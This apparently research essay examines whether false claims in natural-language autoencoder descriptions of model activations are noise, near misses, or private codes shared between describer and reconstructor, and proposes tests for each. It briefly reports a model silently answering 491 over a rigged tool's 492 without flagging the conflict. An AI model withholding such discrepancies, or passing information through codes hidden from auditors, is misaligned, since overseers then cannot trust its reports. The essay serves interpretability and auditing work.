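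Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. This sometimes works well. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already computed the answer and used it instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, supported this explanation. Šekrst and Geld object that such tests are least available for hidden goals and strategic deception, where auditors most need them.

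They recommend reporting identifying and characterizing claims in separate fields, and treating characterizing claims as hypotheses until they pass a test on the model. They also propose using the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's processing. The rate is a sensible warning, but nothing establishes it as a lower bound, since describers could be more accurate about processing than about names and quotations.

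### Three readings of a false claim

Whether a false claim suggests a private code depends on how the reconstructor uses it. In Bazzani and Mossing's example, the passage mentioned Cornell but the describer wrote "Berkeley". The reconstructor may ignore the name, which makes it noise. It may interpret the name in its ordinary sense, as an American university, which makes it a near miss that still conveys the theme. Or it may have learned that this describer writes "Berkeley" when the activation has some unrelated property, such as the passage being an announcement, which would make the name a learned convention.

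| Test | Noise | Near miss | Learned convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "Berkeley" | No change | Reconstruction gets worse | Reconstruction gets worse |
| Replace it with "Stanford" | No change | Little change | Reconstruction gets worse |
| Replace it with the name of a hospital | No change | Reconstruction gets worse | Reconstruction gets worse |
| Replace it with "Cornell" | No change | Same or better | Reconstruction gets worse |
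| Ask an outside reader | Learns nothing from the name | Learns that a university is involved | Misses the hidden property |
| Use an outside reconstructor | No benefit from the name | Similar benefit | Little benefit |

In every case, a person who takes the name literally believes something false. Deleting a claim can show that it isn't noise, but not whether it is a near miss or a convention. Replacing the claim with a close alternative or with the truth is more informative, though each replacement needs a control for unfamiliar wording. A claim can also be partly a near miss and partly a convention.

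The replacement test in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* is evidence against treating all false details as noise. On Anthropic's public checkpoints, which had an FVE of 0.712, replacing names, numbers and quotations lowered FVE by 0.394, more than half of the total. Replacing topics and style lowered it by 0.103. But the replacements often meant something very different from the originals, such as a payment service in place of Bing Maps, so we would expect a loss whether the original false details were near misses or conventions.

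Distant replacements also exaggerate how much the original words contributed. Suppose one component of the activation has a true value of 1 and an average of 0. A nearby false name leads the reconstructor to predict 0.8, for a squared error of 0.04. Deleting the name returns the prediction to 0, for an error of 1. A name from an unrelated field might lead to a prediction of −0.8 and an error of 3.24, more than three times the error from deleting the name. In the Bing Maps example, FVE fell by 0.89, more than twice the pair's average FVE of 0.413. Unless that description had reconstructed unusually well, the new names must have made the reconstruction worse than simply predicting the average activation.

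This helps explain why Denamganaï found small effects. The false rivals changed a few claims at most and kept all quotations, while the replacement test changed every name, number and quotation together. As with Dingeto's edits to single claims, the details left in place could still convey the theme. But a convention spread over several words could be redundant in the same way, so small effects from single edits do not rule one out.

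Evidence from outside readers suggests that much of the text consists of near misses. Lek and colleagues' blind judge could answer most questions about the passages, even though most claims in the descriptions were false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features from the same activations were generally consistent with the descriptions. Those features usually stand for broad concepts, so they can confirm that a passage concerns Korean history but not which book it mentions.

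An experiment by Audrey Anurin, which Denamganaï summarizes, comes close to the swap of reconstructors between separately trained pairs. Anurin gave descriptions from one model's describer to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions relied heavily on invented quotations, but the mismatch removed the equivalent of only part of the gain from joint training, roughly 20% to 60%. If a quotation helps another model's reconstructor, it can't depend entirely on a code private to one pair.

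The lost 20% to 60% could be due partly to private conventions, but also to unfamiliar style and real differences between the two target models. Habits shared through similar example descriptions could explain some of what survived. Learned conventions did form in Dingeto's synthetic pairs. In the released pairs, though, most of the related false claims seem best explained as near misses, and many of the unrelated ones as noise. A good way to look for exceptions would be to replace false names with close alternatives and with the true names.

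### One published description, claim by claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print the description that they edited in the carrot couplet experiment, and it contains several kinds of falsehood. At that point Opus 4.6 had read only the request for a couplet and its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The describer produced five snippets, including these claims:

| Claim in the description | Compared with the prompt | Most plausible reading |
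|---|---|---|
| The text is playful verse involving a carrot | True | – |
| It contains the line "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it" | Wrong words, right meaning | Near miss |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | False, but suits the genre | Near miss |
| Someone asks for help with fixing a poem | False, but close to the request | Near miss |
| It mentions a white jacket and painting in the summer | False and unrelated | Noise, or possibly a convention |
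| Its final token is "rabbit" | False | Possibly a correct report of the model's plan |

The line about the white jacket would be the first thing to test for a code. If it is noise, deleting it should not change the reconstruction. If deleting it makes the reconstruction worse, a trainer could replace it with another line of amateur verse, perhaps about a blue hat and a winter walk. A reconstructor that used the original line only as a sign of casual poetry should do about equally well with the new one. If the reconstruction stayed worse with each of several such replacements, something more specific about the jacket or the painting would be carrying information, and a test with an outside reconstructor could show whether that information was private to the pair.

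The claim about "rabbit" shows a problem with counting false claims. The word isn't in the prompt, so a judge comparing the description with the prompt should mark the claim as contradicted. But Opus normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and steering with the edited description often changed that rhyme. The describer seems to have reported a word the model was planning as if it were already in the prompt. Lek and colleagues excluded predictions about upcoming text from their count, but a plan described as existing text would still count as a false claim. Some of the confabulations they counted could therefore contain correct information about the activation.

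The steering result doesn't fully confirm this interpretation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, Opus did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 write "mouse", but the Haiku pair was trained at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Opus pair may have been trained at a layer where the plan has less influence, or its reconstruction may have been too inaccurate.

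Repetition is another clue to whether a claim is true. "Rabbit" appears in all five snippets, but the white jacket appears in only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. An auditor can therefore give less weight to a detail that appears only once. However, repetition does not protect against a learned convention, because a describer that writes about welders whenever the passage is about eggs could do so at every token.
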